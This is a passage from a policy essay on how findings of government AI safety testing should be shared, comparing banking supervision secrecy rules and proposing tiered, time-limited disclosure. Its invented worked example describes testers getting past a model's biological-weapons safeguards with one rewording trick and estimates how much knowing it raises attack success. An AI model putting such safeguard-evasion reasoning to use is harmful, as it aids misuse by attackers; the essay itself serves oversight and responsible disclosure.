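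Secrecy can also protect a weak or biased tester. The Cato Institute argues that secrecy lets people suspect that a company won approval through cronyism or political standing, or because evaluators overlooked a flaw. Similar suspicions can arise when officials hold a model back. Wills, who favours supervision, accepts that the industry could capture its supervisors, since it has more expertise than they do and pays much better.

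The coalition that wrote to the White House in September 2026, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government, according to Gold. The signatories ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They asked for the rules of the review process, not the results of individual tests, so a signatory could still want every finding to stay secret.

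Testers' work can also be checked in private. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect a random sample of evaluations and the most consequential ones, and make evaluators redo unsupported conclusions at their own expense. This would help, but banking has internal watchdogs too, and their most revealing reports tend to appear after a bank has failed. Regulators also seem to have acted sooner once Congress made them publish enforcement orders, which suggests that publicity adds something private review doesn't.

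### The banking rule, part by part

These arguments support some parts of the banking rule much better than others.

| Part of the banking rule | For AI | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator owns the finding | Drop | A duty of confidence covering specified details |
| The examined company may not disclose it | Mostly drop | A ban on revealing dangerous details and on misleading quotation |
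| Exemption from public records law | Narrow | Protection for dangerous details, but not for conclusions |
| Privilege in court | Drop | Existing privileges and protective orders |
| Privileged papers stay privileged after the regulator sees them | Keep | A new statute covering AI testers |
| Sharing among agencies | Keep and widen | Sharing with foreign testers and others who need to act |
| Publication of formal orders | Keep | Publication of any government demand to delay or withdraw a model |
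| Release after a time | Keep, but shorten | Months for most details, with an exception for weapons science |

Government ownership of findings would cause more trouble for AI than it does for banks. CSI includes anything that derives from a finding. Suppose CAISI gave a developer 300 prompts it had used to attack a safeguard, and the developer trained a better filter on them. The filter would arguably derive from the finding, so the government could claim to own information inside a commercial product. A duty to keep the prompts confidential would protect them without giving the government that claim. The OCC is already narrowing its claim of ownership, so it would be odd for an AI agency to adopt the broader one.

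A general ban on disclosure by developers would also be harder to defend in court. It would stop a company from making true statements about its own product, which invites a First Amendment challenge. Banks have been subject to such a ban for decades, but unlike AI developers, they need a government charter to operate. The ban would also conflict with California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish reports.

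The case for some exemption from FOIA is stronger. Currently, a journalist might be able to obtain an attack method that CAISI's own staff discovered, unless the government had classified it. Congress could close that gap by exempting details that would materially help someone defeat a safeguard or build a weapon. It shouldn't copy Exemption 8, which is broad enough to cover an evaluation's conclusion as well.

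A new privilege in court would mainly hurt people who had already been harmed. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims would want to know what the developer had learned from the government's tests, and when. They would need that evidence more than most shareholders suing a bank do. Judges can already order the parties to keep dangerous details confidential, and the government can already claim privilege for its internal deliberations. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors suggest that agreements with private evaluators set out what happens when a court demands the evaluators' papers, including notifying the developer and requesting a protective order.

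The protection against waiver is probably the most useful part of the banking rule to copy. The statute that lets Example Bank show examiners its lawyers' memo without losing privilege doesn't cover AI testers. According to the same paper on embedded assessments, developers are reluctant to share board minutes and incident reports because sharing them may open them to legal demands. A similar statute for AI would encourage developers to be frank with testers. The public would lose little, since a developer that feared losing privilege would probably not have shared a privileged memo anyway. The statute should preserve only existing privilege. Otherwise developers could protect an ordinary safety report by handing it to CAISI.

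When officials tell a few companies about a danger that others also face, they should have to tell the others within a few days, unless they can give a specific reason for waiting. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its cybersecurity programme Project Glasswing, federal officials met the chief executives of five of the largest US banks at the Treasury. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation website says that neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published any account of what the officials told the banks. Example Bank would not have been at the meeting, although it might well run the same software as the banks that were.

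Bank regulators' practice of publishing formal orders should apply to AI almost unchanged. If the government makes a developer delay or withdraw a model, it should publish what it demanded and the general reason, even if the technical evidence stays secret. The rule should also cover informal demands, because officials could otherwise avoid publicity by telephoning the developer instead of sending an order.

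### How long a finding should last

A rule for AI needs two time limits, one for how long people may rely on a finding and another for how long its details stay secret. For the first, Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate model-level tests as the kind of assurance that goes out of date fastest, because models change and people find new ways around their safeguards.

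The reassuring part of a finding usually goes out of date first. A conclusion that the safeguards hold may stop being true within a week if someone discovers a new way around them. But if testers conclude that the model can help with a weapon, that normally remains true of that version, and they may later find that it can help more than they thought. A developer should therefore not be able to treat an entire finding as expired because the reassuring part is out of date.

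The 25-year limit that the OCC and the FDIC proposed for old bank records would be far too long for most AI findings. By then the model would be obsolete, and most of the people who could have learned from the test would have moved on to other work. Six months is a more sensible starting point for findings that describe how to defeat a safeguard, because it gives the developer time to repair the safeguard and other companies time to check their own. Details of how to make a weapon should have no automatic release date, since a dangerous laboratory procedure doesn't become safe when a newer model comes out, but an independent panel could review them every two years.

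### Who should see which part

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* used the term "differential disclosure" in 2024 for giving different people different amounts of information. Among the recent proposals, Kalkar and colleagues offer the most developed version. They would give the full report to the developer and an oversight body, and to a regulator or court where the developer needs to correct something. Bodies that settle disputes would see the parts relevant to their cases. A business using the model would learn how the model performed in its own setting, but would not see the developer's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous totals, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits.

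Brundage and colleagues similarly want full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for outsiders. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors go further and want evaluators working inside a company to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A detailed report lets readers judge the evidence, but it takes longer to clear and gives the developer more to dispute. The right amount of detail probably depends on the subject. A short summary is enough for a biological weapons test, where much of the evidence is dangerous. Evaluators can usually disclose much more from a review of whether a company investigates its safety alarms.

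Whoever controls the redactions can undo all of this. The embedded assessments paper would let the developer remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluator would have to state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. More developers might agree to reviews on those terms, but readers would reasonably suspect the worst whenever a developer used the clause, and they wouldn't know what to guard against. The paper recommends guaranteeing that developers can't block publication, which seems right.

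### One finding under three rules

Suppose CAISI finishes testing a model on 1 March, a month before its planned release. The figures in this example are invented. Volunteers with little biology training who used the model without its safeguards got 60 per cent of the steps right in a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon. Volunteers who had only the internet got 20 per cent right. CAISI concludes that the model gives serious help. With the safeguards on, CAISI's testers got a useful answer in 6 of 300 attempts, so the safeguards usually work.

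All six successes came from the 20 attempts that used one particular way of rewording the request. Someone who didn't know about this rewording, and whose attempts were as varied as the testers', would succeed about 2 per cent of the time and need about 50 attempts on average. Someone who knew it would succeed 30 per cent of the time and need between three and four. These estimates treat each attempt as independent and ignore the chance that the developer would notice and close the account. Publishing the rewording would therefore make each attempt about 15 times as likely to succeed. Publishing only the 2 per cent figure would show customers that "usually" doesn't mean a determined person would fail, without giving attackers that advantage.

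The banking column in the table is for a hypothetical case in which Congress has given CAISI the Federal Reserve's rule and the 25-year limit that the OCC has proposed. The contract column is for one in which CAISI has agreed not to disclose anything without the developer's consent. The tiered column uses the time limits suggested above.

| Who | Full banking rule | Contract that gives the developer control | Tiered rule |
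|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full report on 1 March | Full report on 1 March | Full report on 1 March |
| Other US agencies with a role in biosecurity | Full report in March, if CAISI decides to share it | Whatever the developer agrees to, whenever it agrees | Full report by 8 March |
| AISI | Full report, if US officials approve and AISI promises confidentiality | Whatever the developer agrees to, whenever it agrees | The trick and the test results by 8 March, in confidence |
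| Other developers | Nothing, without special permission | Nothing, unless the developer warns them | The trick by 8 March, in confidence |
| Business customers | Nothing, without special permission | Whatever the developer tells them | The public summary on 1 April, and advice on their own use of the model |
| The public | Nothing until 25 years later, unless CAISI makes an exception | Whatever the developer puts in its system card | A summary on 1 April and the trick on 1 September, but not the weapons science |

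Under the banking rule, the developer can repair its filter in March but can't tell customers why. It can publish the results of any tests it ran itself. If those tests were less thorough than CAISI's and found that the model gave no serious help, its system card could reassure readers while the developer knew of contrary evidence it wasn't allowed to mention. Example Bank can avoid this problem by publishing its own liquidity figures, but a developer that can't reproduce the government's test has no equivalent results to publish.

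The contract allows the developer to warn everybody on 1 March, which is an advantage over the banking rule, and a responsible company might do so. A less responsible one could write that "government testers found that our safeguards blocked 98 per cent of attempts" and leave out what happened when the safeguards were off. That statement might break SB 53's rule against misleading statements. But to enforce it, an official in Sacramento would have to suspect that something was missing, and CAISI would have promised not to disclose the omitted results.

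Under the tiered rule, the public summary has to include both halves of the finding. It might read:

> We tested this version in February. Without its safeguards, it gave people with little training serious help with a task related to biological weapons. With its safeguards on, 6 of 300 attempts to get such help succeeded. We have withheld the method and the biological details. The developer has since changed its safeguards, and we have not finished testing the new ones.

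CAISI would update the summary after the second test. If the trick still worked in August, the developer or CAISI could ask an independent reviewer for permission to keep it secret beyond 1 September. The reviewer would have to publish any extension, but not the detailed reason for it. Customers would then know that a weakness had remained for six months, and the developer would have a good reason to fix it before the deadline.

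The summary should still appear on 1 April if the developer cancelled the release, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The summary could leave out the model's name and commercial purpose, since outsiders mainly need to know that a company has a model with this capability and how well the company controls it.

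Developers also have the most reason to dislike the tiered rule of the three, because under it they can't suppress a bad result or rely on the government to keep it quiet. As long as testing is voluntary, some developers might refuse, and then nobody outside those companies would learn anything. Compulsory testing would solve that. Until Congress requires it, CAISI could publish a list of the models it has asked to test and the developers' answers, so customers could at least see who had refused.
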